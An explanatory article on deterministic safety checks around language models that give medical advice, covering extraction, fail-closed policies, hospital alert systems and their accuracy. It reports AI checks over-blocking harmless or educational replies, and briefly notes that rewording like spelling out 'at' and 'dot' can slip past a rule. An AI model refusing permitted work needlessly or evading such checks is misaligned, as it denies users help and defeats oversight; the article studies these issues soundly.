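# Rule-based safety checks around language models that give high-stakes advice

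## What a rule-based check around a language model is

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A rule-based safety check, or deterministic guardrail, is a fixed, hand-written test that a developer applies to the model's input or output. It always gives the same result for the same facts. Most of the examples come from medicine. One rule fires when an answer pairs two drugs that are dangerous together, and another fires when a reply to a suicidal user lacks a crisis number. The software around the model then blocks the answer, changes it or attaches a warning. A signal that a check has fired is called a flag. Hospitals have run similar checks on doctors' prescriptions for decades, and most of the evidence about how well such checks work comes from that use.

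### Why builders do not rely on the model alone

A chatbot asked the same question twice will usually give different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and the software draws one at random. The answers still vary when developers set the software to always take the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can slightly change the result, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. In the company's test, 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist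 Richard Feynman produced 80 distinct texts. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Rewriting the calculations made all 1,000 texts match but slowed the software. In a separate timing test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the rewritten calculations.

When a language model is asked the same question more than once, how much the substance of its answers varies depends on the task. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against current Australian clinical policy, two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 answers. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 computer-security questions to five models ten times each. Between 90% and 97% of the questions got consistent answers, depending on the model.

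Open-ended medical judgement looks much less consistent. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an open-weight OpenAI model could find medication problems in the coded records of real UK National Health Service patients. Over ten runs per patient, the output was highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients. If the first run found a problem, later runs also found one 96.4% of the time, but if it found none, later runs agreed only 62.9% of the time. That model is well behind the best of late 2026, so the figures are better read as a warning about the task than as a measurement of current chatbots.

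Models also state false things in the same confident prose as true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training does not fix this, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores better. One 2025 model, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

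In three separate cases, the model that Normand and colleagues tested wrongly implied that Monomil XL, a British brand of a heart drug, contained clopidogrel, was a calcium channel blocker, or was an opioid. They point out that an automatic lookup in an official drug dictionary could catch such errors. But factual errors made up only 25 of the 178 failures they counted. Far more came from misreading the patient's situation. In one such case, which a dictionary lookup would not catch, the model recommended restarting every heart medicine that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier.

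Even for plain facts, someone has to keep the lookup table current. *AusClinBench* sorted 153 wrong answers by type: 66% gave an Australian rule that had since changed, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that appears in no rule. A check that used an outdated table would approve many of the outdated answers.

### Rules, guard models and safety training

Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a software company's recipe for developers from August 2026, shows the basic pattern. A language model sorts users' posts into "safe", "review" and "block". In one example, a post praises a product and invites readers to write to an email address, and the model labels it safe. A hand-written rule then finds the address and changes the verdict to "block", and the system keeps the model's reasoning for audits. Rules in this design can only make a verdict stricter. Temporal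 argues that they are needed because models hallucinate and attackers can manipulate models through the text they read. Persuasive wording doesn't affect a rule that checks for an email address, though spelling out "at" and "dot" might well get past it.

A guard model does a similar job, but it is a second trained model that judges whether text is safe without following written rules. Llama Guard, described in *Enhancing Guardrails for Safe and Secure Healthcare AI* (Gangavarapu, 2024), sorts users' prompts and models' replies into categories of risk. A guard model can recognise a dangerous request in wording that no rule-writer foresaw. However, *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that nobody can guarantee a guard model's reliability, because each result depends on how well the model has learned the categories.

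In safety training, developers adjust the main model until it tends to refuse or take care by itself. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) called the results "embedded" rails and distinguished them from "programmable" rails. Their toolkit, an early one of its kind, came from the chip company NVIDIA and sat between the user and the model. Developers wrote the permitted paths of a conversation in a small language called Colang and could attach their own Python code.

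The toolkit was programmable, but its moderation and fact-checking rails were not deterministic, because they sent each message to a language model for a verdict. With GPT-3.5, the moderation rails raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 93% to nearly 99%, while also blocking 2% of helpful ones. Rebedea and colleagues advised against using the toolkit as the only safeguard. People have since used "guardrail" for both rule-based and model-based checks, so it helps to ask whether a rule or a model makes the decision in a given product.

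### Which part is deterministic

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a check for mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on four rules, one of which requires any reply to a user in crisis to include a recognised crisis resource. The check applies the rules to sixteen facts about the conversation, such as whether the user mentions lethal means, rather than to the text itself. Turning free text into named values like these is called fact extraction. A language model extracts fifteen of the facts, and ordinary text matching determines the last, which is whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers.

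Lyu and colleagues require that "identical facts must yield identical decisions", but they note that this holds only for the rule evaluation. The verdict can still change if the extraction changes. When a fact remains unknown, their fail-closed system assumes the more dangerous value, which makes blocking more likely.

A language model can also give repeatable verdicts. Lyu and colleagues had one judge the same conversations directly, with random sampling turned off, and its verdicts did not change over three runs. But with rules, anyone can recompute a verdict from a named rule and a list of facts, and so can tell whether the rule or one of the facts was wrong.

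### Where a check can sit

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the current documentation for the same toolkit, lists five stages where a developer can add a check and describes the user's input and the model's output as the most common. There are four places where checks matter for advice about medicines.

- **The user's message.** A check here can catch a crisis signal before the model writes a word, but the model's suggestion does not exist yet.
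- **The patient record.** Drug lists, allergies and kidney tests supply facts that the user never typed, if the system has a record at all.
- **The draft answer.** Gangavarapu's design pulls the drug names out of the draft, looks them up in a medical knowledge base, and sends the draft back for correction if a name is unknown. This stops an invented drug and lets through a real one that is wrong for the patient.
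- **An action**, such as a prescription or refill that the model submits through other software. Drug, dose and quantity already sit in separate fields by then, which removes much of the work of fact extraction.

Checks on actions come closest to what hospitals already do.

### The older relative: prescribing software

In most US hospitals, doctors enter orders into a computer. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a classic study in which about 90% of inpatient medication errors arose when someone ordered a drug or transcribed the order. Ordering is therefore a sensible point for a check. Hospitals usually pair order entry with clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts or advice. It typically compares an order with dose limits, known allergies and the patient's other drugs. Most decision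 support functions are sets of hand-written rules, according to *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* (2016).

Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, describe how this works at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. When the prescriber enters a drug, the software checks for interactions with drugs the same patient has on order within seven days before or after. It uses a commercial database, and the hospital's own experts have regraded the most serious entries. For a very severe interaction, it shows an interruptive alert, which the prescriber must answer before going on with work, and continuing requires a typed reason and a password. For a severe interaction, it shows a window that doesn't require a reason. It lists all other interactions in a passive bar that the prescriber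 can choose to open.

An override is a decision to go ahead despite a flag, whether or not that decision is right. Prescribers in Leuven overrode 88.2% of the very severe alerts. A hard stop prevents overrides or allows them only with another person's approval. Designers worry about alert fatigue, in which people respond less to flags as they see more of them.

Leuven's seven-day window also shows that a deterministic check can be consistently wrong. A doctor who stops one blood thinner and starts another, with no overlap, gets the alert every time. A check's accuracy therefore has to be measured. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a check flags, specificity is the share of safe cases that it leaves alone, and positive predictive value is the share of flags that point to a real danger. The same measures apply to a model. The one that Normand and colleagues tested flagged all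 206 patients with a real problem (sensitivity 100%) and left alone 59 of the 71 without one (specificity 83%), so 206 of its 218 flags were right (positive predictive value 94.5%). The reviewing clinician could see the model's output while grading it, which probably inflates these numbers.

A check around a chatbot borrows the rule and loses much of what surrounds it.

| | Hospital prescribing software | Consumer chatbot |
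|---|---|---|
| What the check receives | An order with separate fields for drug, dose and frequency | Free text from the user and the model |
| The patient's other drugs | Usually in the same system | What the user mentions, unless a record is connected |
| Who reads the flag | The prescriber, sometimes a pharmacist too | Usually the patient alone |
| How that person can get past it | Override, often with a stated reason | Ignore it, or reword the question |

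The second row is starting to change. ChatGPT's health feature can draw on medical records if the user connects them (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges of Auditing*). In the paper's test on 50 patient questions, the feature activated for 42, and the other eight all concerned the health of someone other than the user. A daughter asking on behalf of her father may therefore get an answer that takes no account of anyone's drug list.

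### One question, from text to person

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin asks a chatbot what to take for a urinary infection, and the model suggests trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Warfarin prevents clots by blocking the activation of vitamin K, which the body needs to make several clotting factors. The safe dose range is narrow, so patients have regular blood tests. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two likely reasons why the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect: it inhibits CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and it kills gut bacteria that produce vitamin K. In one study the paper reviews, older patients on warfarin who had urinary infections had 2.8 times the odds of an upper gut bleed with this antibiotic as with amoxicillin or ampicillin. The comparison is fair because both groups had taken an antibiotic.

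The *text* is the patient's message and the model's draft. On another run, the model might have named a different antibiotic, and there would have been no error for the check to catch.

The next step is to extract the *facts*, which here are that the patient takes warfarin and the draft suggests trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The extraction has to recognize brand names such as Bactrim, and distinguish a draft that suggests the antibiotic from one that only warns against it. Flagging and replacing the warning would be over-blocking, the loss of safe and useful advice. If the patient never mentions warfarin, it is unknown whether they take it, and a fail-closed system would block this antibiotic for everyone who had not ruled warfarin out.

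The *rule* is the easy part. If the current drugs include warfarin and the suggested drugs include trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, it fires.

For the *action*, the system that Lyu and colleagues built offers two options: keep the reply and append a line that refers the user to a professional, or replace the reply with a standard message. Severity alone does not settle the choice. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) describes a study in which something close to a hard stop on this pair of drugs delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

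The last part is the *person*, here a patient with a painful infection and no clinician in the conversation. Where the antibiotic needs a prescription, the patient still has to go through a doctor and a pharmacist to get it, unless they have tablets left over at home. If the check replaces the draft before the patient reads it, the episode is a near miss, an error caught and corrected before it reaches the patient. If the patient takes the tablets and bleeds, it is an adverse drug event, meaning harm caused by a medicine. In one study that Vega and colleagues cite, the odds of a gut bleed peaked six to ten days after patients started the antibiotic. The conversation is long over by then, and the company that runs the chatbot will probably never learn of the bleed.

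## Turning free text into facts that a rule can test

Software has to pull the two facts in the warfarin example out of ordinary sentences, which people can phrase in many ways. Four variations are enough to show where each extraction method breaks:

- The patient writes "I'm on Coumadin", a brand of warfarin, or the draft suggests "Bactrim", a brand of the antibiotic.
- The draft says "Do not take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with warfarin".
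- The patient writes that they take "5 g" of warfarin a day and means 5 mg.
- The patient takes "two tablets a day". Warfarin tablets come in several strengths, so this is not yet a dose.

The interaction rule needs only the drug names. Suppose the system also has a rule that blocks impossible doses of warfarin, which units and tablets do affect.

### Exact text matching

The simplest method searches the text for a fixed string. A search for "warfarin" misses the brand name Coumadin, and a search for "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole" misses Bactrim. Both searches also match when a sentence uses the generic names to warn against combining the drugs, so a rule against the combination flags correct advice.

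Text matching works much better when the rule requires a particular string. Lyu and colleagues' mental-health check uses it to look for 988 or 911 in a chatbot's reply. When they reran the system with random sampling, the final verdict changed between runs in 37 of 294 conversations, but the result of this search never changed. However, the check would pass a reply that called 988 a waste of time, and it fails one that says "call a crisis line" without the digits. Two of the five chatbots in their test never wrote either number.

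Regular expressions extend the method from fixed strings to patterns, such as a number followed by "tablet" and then "daily". Haaker, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure*, compared five ways of extracting a daily dose from almost 30,000 prescription instructions. These included RxSig, a set of patterns that a team member had written earlier for opioid prescriptions, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On the held-out test data, RxSig extracted 6,845 doses correctly and 71 wrongly, while GPT-4o extracted 7,051 correctly and 179 wrongly. These counts give a positive predictive value of 99% for RxSig and about 97.5% for GPT-4o, although the paper's table gives 96% for GPT-4o. RxSig's sensitivity was 92%, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-4o.

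Part of the difference probably arises because RxSig marks an instruction as uncertain and gives no dose if any number other than a date remains after the patterns have matched. In a hospital, a pharmacist can then read the instruction, but with a consumer chatbot there is usually nobody to do this.

Patterns can also produce wrong facts without warning. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested small models that read prescriptions on a phone. A fixed rule then checked the model's dosing numbers against the text within 50 characters of the drug's name. With one of the models, this rule introduced all five dosing errors. It changed atorvastatin from once to twice a day because the 50 characters included "BD" (twice daily) from the metformin line. It also shortened a course of cetirizine from five days to three because of the azithromycin line. A deterministic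 rule could similarly give warfarin the dose of a nearby drug in a long medication list, and it would repeat the mistake every time.

### Drug dictionaries and standard codes

A drug dictionary solves most of the brand-name problem. RxNorm, a standard vocabulary of drug names in the United States, gives a code to each ingredient and combination of ingredients, and links brand names to those codes. Looking up "Bactrim" or "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole" leads to the same code. The rule compares codes, so its author doesn't have to list every name for a drug.

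The lookup also has to handle the names people type. *RxMap* (Korpela, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 22,624 distinct medication entries from a US survey dataset. RxNorm matching alone, which tolerates small differences in spelling, had an F1 score of 0.859. F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity into one number with a maximum of 1. The matching often failed on misspellings, on brand names such as "LO-OVRAL-28" and on cut-off names such as "SULFAMET". The last is presumably the start of sulfamethoxazole, one of the two drugs in the antibiotic from the warfarin example. If the lookup found no code for it, the interaction rule would not fire.

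The score rose to 0.966 when a language model first turned each entry into a list of ingredients and RxNorm then supplied the codes. RxMap also compares the model's ingredient list with the dictionary's. It marks the match as high confidence if the two lists agree, and as low confidence if only the model's list can be matched. Most of the remaining errors were in the low-confidence group. The answer key also has some questionable mappings. For example, it maps "DIPHEN-ATROP" to the antihistamine diphenhydramine plus atropine, but the entry more likely means diphenoxylate with atropine, a common diarrhoea medicine.

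A drug name that is missing from the dictionary could be a misspelling or a new product. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026) tested a spell-checker on drug names from nursing-home records, which contained real errors such as "morphin sulfate" and "Zorfan" for Zofran. The spell-checker, loaded with four-fifths of RxNorm's names, caught 99.5% of the misspellings, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 29% of the correctly spelled names. Among correctly spelled names outside the loaded RxNorm lists, it flagged about 70%. Small language models trained for the task raised fewer false alarms but missed more misspellings. Brand names were the hardest for every method and made up 73 of the 99 correct names that all five methods wrongly flagged.

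Dictionaries don't help with the other three variations. Looking up the drug in "Do not take Bactrim" gives the right code, but the rule still fires, even though the sentence is a warning. RxNorm lists the strengths in which warfarin is sold, but not which of them the patient has at home. A simple conversion table turns "5 g" into 5,000 mg, and the dose rule then fires. It should fire even if the patient only mistyped, because someone should check the dose with them.

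### A language model as fact extractor

To use a language model for extraction, a developer gives it the conversation and a list of questions and asks for the answers in a fixed format. Software can force the output to fit that format. This guarantees that a dose field contains a number but not that the number is right.

Models are good at identifying drug names, including in informal writing. In *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026), the best model reached an F1 of 0.969 on medication names in patients' own posts. The models also reliably detected that someone had a side effect, but did less well at identifying how severe it was, when it happened and whether it came back.

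A prescription contains several details, so small error rates add up. *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems* (Fei, Turali and colleagues, 2025) used models to read prescriptions for opioid addiction from five clinics and compared the output with 10,369 records annotated by medical professionals. The best model gave usable output for 93.4% of the records and got every field right in 93.0% of those, so about 87% of all records were fully correct. At one clinic, it gave usable output for only 52% of records.

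One recurring error involved units. When a record gave a quantity such as "250 g", the models sometimes returned 250 as the number of tablets or films a day. The same error with "5 g" of warfarin would put 5 in the dose field without a unit, and a rule that assumes milligrams would accept it, although the text as written describes a thousandfold overdose. Fei and colleagues fixed the problem with hand-written unit and plausibility checks, which tested the extracted values before anything else could use them.

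At one clinic, about a fifth of the records lacked key entries, and the team filled in a missing daily quantity with the typical value for that drug. This is reasonable for estimating how many days of treatment patients had received. It would be a serious mistake if a dose rule then checked the data, because it would turn an unknown dose into a normal one.

Extraction systems can misread doses given in tablets even when the instruction states the strength. Haaker and colleagues found that GPT-4o turned "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day" into 25 mg a day, apparently halving a figure that already described the half tablet. *Automatic Posology Structuration* (2025), a study of French dosing instructions, reports similar errors. Gemini 1.5 Flash misread how an instruction to take two capsules "morning and evening" divided the dose over the day, and NERL, the other system in the study,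 missed the word for tablet in an unusually ordered instruction. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash are now old, and current models probably make fewer such errors. But no model can recover a tablet strength that the patient never gave, so "two tablets a day" should be extracted as a count of two and an unknown dose.

Language models improve on string matching most clearly in handling negation, but even the best models in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) occasionally reversed the meaning of phrases such as "no evidence of" in medical notes. Drugs that the patient has stopped pose a related problem. "I came off warfarin in March" contains the word "warfarin" but usually should not trigger the rule. For *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, reviewers checked statements about stopped drugs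 that a model had extracted, and confirmed 93 of 100 for diabetes drugs and 98 of 100 for statins. They could not reliably estimate how many such statements the model had missed.

Some texts mention a drug without advising anyone to take it. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating medical models, reports that the system's drug check refused too many educational tasks that merely named medicines. The revised check applies only to text that tells a patient or clinician what to do, such as a translated prescription or a discharge handout. The system must therefore decide which kind of text it is handling before it applies any rule, which adds another judgement that can be wrong.

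The extractor may also correct an error in the text instead of copying it. If the draft says "take 50 mg of warfarin daily" and the extractor returns 5 mg, a far more usual dose, the rule will pass the error it was meant to catch. There is some evidence for this risk from question answering. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered reference documents and asked models about them. One document originally gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine as 30 mg. When they changed it to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45. When they changed it to 300 mg, it answered 20, as it had without the document. Across the whole test, models repeated a value less often the further it was from their own answer, which is sensible when answering questions but not when extracting facts.

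More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models reports of real clinical trials in which they had replaced the treatment with something absurd or toxic, such as heroin or mustard gas. The models mostly reported the results as if nothing was wrong, and prompts that urged scepticism helped only a little. But the study didn't alter the numbers in the reports, and neither team asked the models simply to copy out values, so it is still unknown how often an extractor "corrects" an impossible dose. A developer can require that every extracted number also appear in the text near the drug's name, but the phone software had a rule of roughly this kind, and that rule moved doses from one drug to another.

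| | Exact matching | Drug dictionary | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coumadin" or "Bactrim" | Misses it unless the developer listed it | Finds it if the spelling is close | Usually finds it, even if misspelled |
| "Do not take…" | Finds the drug and ignores the negation | Same | Usually right, occasionally reversed |
| "5 g" for "5 mg" | Keeps the unit if the pattern includes it | No help | May drop the unit or change the number |
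| "Two tablets a day" | Gives a count without a strength | Lists possible strengths | May guess a strength |

The methods fail on different inputs, so it makes sense to combine them. Haaker and colleagues suggest running the patterns first and using a language model only for text the patterns can't parse, with a person reviewing the model's output. They also suggest trusting a dose only when both methods agree on it.

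A language model can also both read the text and make the decision. HELIOT, the system described in *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs* (De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis), reads notes about a patient's past drug reactions and decides whether to show an alert. It reached an F1 of 0.987 on 1,000 synthetic cases, which may be tidier than real notes. Because no fixed rule makes the final decision, it is hard to tell whether a wrong alert came from a misread note or from bad judgement.

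### Sixteen facts about a conversation

Lyu and colleagues separated extraction from judgement in their October 2026 study of mental-health chatbots, and measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing so. Seven of the sixteen extracted facts describe the user's message and nine describe the reply. Four of the seven are crisis signals: an indication of planned or intended harm, acute distress, a mention of lethal means, and a question about medication quantities. If any is present, the severity is "crisis". Otherwise, the severity is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for how far the person's symptoms impair daily life. Four checks then use these facts.

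| Check | When it fires | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resource | The severity is "crisis" or the context is self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Replaces the reply with a message that gives crisis resources |
| Referral | The severity is moderate or higher, and the reply doesn't suggest a licensed professional | Keeps the reply and adds a referral line |
| Medication boundary | The reply names a medication and gives a dose or an instruction for taking it | Replaces the reply |
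| Non-reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour | Replaces the reply |

Negation is hard to handle even here. The reply "1,200 calories is too low", which rejects the number, still counts as giving a numeric target because both clinicians preferred the cautious reading.

Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 294 conversations, each with one user message and one chatbot reply. They used Llama-3.3-70B in two ways. As an extractor, it supplied fifteen of the facts to the rules. As a judge, it received the text of the rules and gave verdicts directly. The two methods reached the same final outcome in 104 conversations, or 35.4%. The team tried several adjustments to the judge, but none raised agreement above 41.5%.

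Low agreement doesn't show which method is right, but the judge's error is clear in one group of disagreements. Of the 294 replies, 65 already contained 988 or 911, yet the judge required adding a crisis resource in 55 of them. When used as an extractor on those 55 replies, the same model detected a recognised resource in 54, so it could identify the fact and still misapply the rule. The rule-based system can't make this error because it applies the rule directly to the result of a text match. The judge did not receive that result, so the comparison is somewhat uneven.

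The judge did better against the clinicians' labels, though. Among 81 messages with no violation, the rules raised a false crisis alarm in 39 and the judge in 23. Each method missed 2 of the 13 real violations, but 13 cases are too few to show which method detects violations better. In another 50 conversations selected as harmless, the rules blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked 4. The labels are uncertain. Two trainees produced them, and the team settled disagreements on 52 of the 94 messages by taking the more experienced trainee's view.

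### What a proof about the rules covers

Because the rules are logical formulas, software can be used to prove that they have certain properties. Lyu and colleagues proved seven using Z3, a solver that searches for any combination of values that would break a stated property. If no such combination exists, the property is proved. One of the seven is that severity reaches "crisis" exactly when a crisis signal is present. Another is that disordered eating below crisis severity never triggers the crisis-resource check, an exception one of the clinicians specified.

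A separate program went through every valid combination of facts and confirmed that each one leads to exactly one outcome and that every check is triggered by at least one combination. The four crisis signals can take 2⁴ = 16 combinations of values, and the two grades have four levels each, which gives another 16. The context has four possible values. The nine yes-or-no facts about the reply would give 512 combinations, but a resource can be recognised only if it is present, which leaves 384. The total is 16 × 16 × 4 × 384 = 393,216 combinations.

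When a clinician changes a rule, the solver can recheck the whole set in seconds and reveal unintended side effects. But its proofs assume that the extracted facts are true. If the extractor wrongly labels a message as mentioning lethal means, the system blocks a good reply even though every theorem still holds. The proofs also don't cover dangers for which nobody wrote a rule.

Similar errors can occur when someone translates a rule into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for AI agents, reports on language models that translated ordinary instructions into a formal planning language. The grammar was correct 96.1% of the time, but the meaning was correct only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A proof about a mistranslated rule gives false assurance. Lyu and colleagues reduced this risk by having both clinicians review the rules in plain language, but the clinicians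 did not review the extracted facts in the same way. They marked which checks were relevant to each message, but not whether each of the fifteen model-supplied facts was true, so the study has no accuracy figure for most of them.

A revision of the system showed how much its decisions depend on extraction. After the clinicians settled some open issues, the team updated the rules and reworded the extractor's questions. On 500 prompts that sound risky but that most guard models on a panel had judged harmless, the number of blocked replies rose from 30 (6.0%) to 80 (16.0%). The rewording caused nearly all of the increase. Applying the new rules to the facts extracted with the old questions changed only one of the 500 outcomes, but the system blocked 74 replies when the team applied the old rules to the new facts.

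Most of the extra blocking came from a narrower definition of acute distress. The extractor now left that fact undetermined in 56 conversations, and the system treated each one as a crisis. On the messages that clinicians had labelled, the same revision had seemed acceptable because it raised the specificity of the crisis signal from 27.6% to 60.5% while lowering its sensitivity from 94.4% to 83.3%. A team that tested only on those messages would not have seen the extra blocking.

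### What to do when a fact is unknown

Those 56 blocks came from the fail-closed policy, which treats unknown facts as the worst case. The policy affected milder outcomes even more. Of the 500 replies, 364 gained a referral line, 359 of them because the extractor had left distress or impairment undetermined and the system had defaulted to "high". Only 56 other replies went through unchanged.

Lyu and colleagues reran the same facts under two other policies for handling unknowns. When unknown facts counted as harmless, the system passed 471 replies unchanged, added a referral line to 5 and blocked 24. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a human reviewer diverted 431 of the 500, which would overwhelm most services. The choice mattered far less on the original 294 conversations, where treating unknowns as harmless changed only 2 outcomes and the review policy diverted 42 conversations.

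The downsides of failing closed therefore depend on the conversations and on how the extractor uses "undetermined". The extractor had no instruction on whether to label a message with no sign of distress "none" or "undetermined". Adding one sentence to settle this might remove many of the 359 referral lines, but nobody has tested it. There is also no evidence that the policy catches any crisis that the alternatives would miss. The clinicians saw the downsides and kept the policy, which is defensible for suicide risk because a missed crisis can be fatal, while an unneeded referral line does little harm.

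Blocking the antibiotic when the answer is unknown is harder to defend for the warfarin rule, because most people who ask about a urinary infection don't take warfarin and won't say so. The chatbot could instead ask whether the user takes a blood thinner. This takes one extra message but replaces the unknown with a fact.

Other systems record doubt as a value between yes and no. *PL-Guard* (2026) writes its rules in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. Suppose the extractor gives a 70% chance that the patient takes warfarin and a 90% chance that the draft suggests the antibiotic. If the two are independent, the probability that the rule applies is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. The developer must choose how high this probability must be for the system to act, and the result is only as good as the extractor's probabilities. PL-Guard also uses a language model to translate the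 written policy into rules, which can introduce the translation errors described above.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) checks whether a model has translated a sentence faithfully into logic. It abstains when it can't reach a definite answer, so the system doesn't treat an inconclusive check as evidence of an error. As with the review policy, abstaining helps only if there is another way to handle the undecided cases.

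### Whether errors can be traced

Lyu and colleagues accept that the quality of extraction limits what their proofs can guarantee. They claim that the system makes errors traceable, but they don't claim that its verdicts are safer. Each verdict comes with the check that decided it, every other check that fired, and a list of the facts the system had to assume, so a developer can work out whether to fix the extractor or the rule.

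The study's own results give the best support for this argument. The team could find the cause of the jump from 6.0% to 16.0% only because they had stored the facts and could run the old and new rules over them. When random sampling changed 37 of the rule-based system's verdicts, they traced all 37 to particular facts. Under the same conditions, 30 of the judge's verdicts changed, but the team had no comparable record to inspect. The traceable system was slower, though, taking about 14 seconds per conversation compared with about 4 for the judge.

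A trace shows which facts led to a verdict, but someone still has to check those facts against the conversation. No study has tested whether traces help an independent auditor find errors, and Lyu and colleagues say the system isn't ready for users. Traces are likely to help more with false alarms than with missed dangers. If the check wrongly blocks an answer about Bactrim, the user may complain, and a developer can then look up the faulty fact. But if the extractor misses the word "Coumadin", no flag appears, so nobody has a reason to open the trace.

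## What the rules know and which dangers they miss

Even when software extracts every fact correctly, it finds only the dangers that someone has written a rule for. In a 2018 national test, the average US hospital's software missed about a third of dangerous orders.

### The main kinds of medication rule

| Kind of rule | What makes it fire | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | Two drugs are dangerous together | The new drug and everything the patient already takes |
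| Dose range | A single or daily dose is outside set limits | Drug, strength, unit and frequency, sometimes age and weight |
| Allergy | The drug matches or resembles one the patient has reacted to | An allergy list and a table of related drugs |
| Laboratory value | A test result makes the drug or dose unsafe | A recent result with its unit and date |
| Duplicate | Two drugs do the same job | All current drugs, their classes and often how the patient takes them |

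Hospitals also have rules about age, pregnancy, existing diagnoses and the route by which a drug enters the body.

Rules of the same kind can differ a lot in how much they take into account. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018), a review of 69 articles, describes basic systems that check a prescription against the patient's allergy list and drugs related to those on it. More complex systems also consider whether the patient has since taken the drug without trouble.

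Most hospitals buy their rules from a company that maintains a drug database. For each drug interaction, the database typically grades how serious the harm could be and how good the evidence is. The hospital chooses the lowest grades that will trigger an alert, and it can regrade individual drug pairs, as the Leuven hospital did. For dose rules, it can choose how far a prescription must exceed the recommended dose to trigger an alert. The same prescription can therefore trigger an alert at one hospital but not at another that uses the same database.

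For the warfarin example, a rule in a chatbot could look like this:

```
WARFARIN   = codes for all warfarin products
ANTIBIOTIC = codes for all trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole products

if the draft suggests a drug in ANTIBIOTIC:
    if the patient's current drugs are unknown:
        ask "Do you take warfarin or another blood thinner?"
    else if the patient takes a drug in WARFARIN:
        raise a flag with severity "severe"
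    else:
        raise no flag
```

A program can run these lines correctly and still miss harm in four ways:

- No rule exists for the danger. The lines above do nothing for a patient who is allergic to sulfa drugs, the family to which sulfamethoxazole belongs.
- The patient fact is absent. If the system has a drug list but the list omits warfarin, the rule treats the patient as someone who doesn't take it.
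- The knowledge is out of date. A company may launch a new brand of the antibiotic whose code is not in the list.
- The rule has silently stopped working, for example because someone changed the code for warfarin in another part of the software.

### Dangers without an active rule

The best evidence on coverage comes from a test by the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that campaigns for hospital safety. Experts made up patients and dangerous orders for them, nearly all based on real cases in which a patient was injured or died. A clinician at each hospital enters the orders into its working software and records whether a warning or block appears. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose software flags too many of them. The score is the share of dangerous orders that the software catches, so it measures sensitivity on this set.

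Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed results from 2,314 hospitals. The average test score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. The number of hospitals taking the test also grew, from 157 to 1,812, so part of the rise may come from a change in which hospitals took part. Participation was voluntary, and Classen and colleagues think hospitals outside the sample probably do worse.

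The averages hide a large gap between basic and advanced rules. In 2018, basic rules, such as those for allergies, interactions and single doses, caught 85.6% of the relevant orders. Advanced rules, which mostly need laboratory results, diagnoses or the patient's age, caught 46.1%. Allergy rules did best at 98.4%, while rules that compare a drug with the patient's diagnoses caught only 33.2%.

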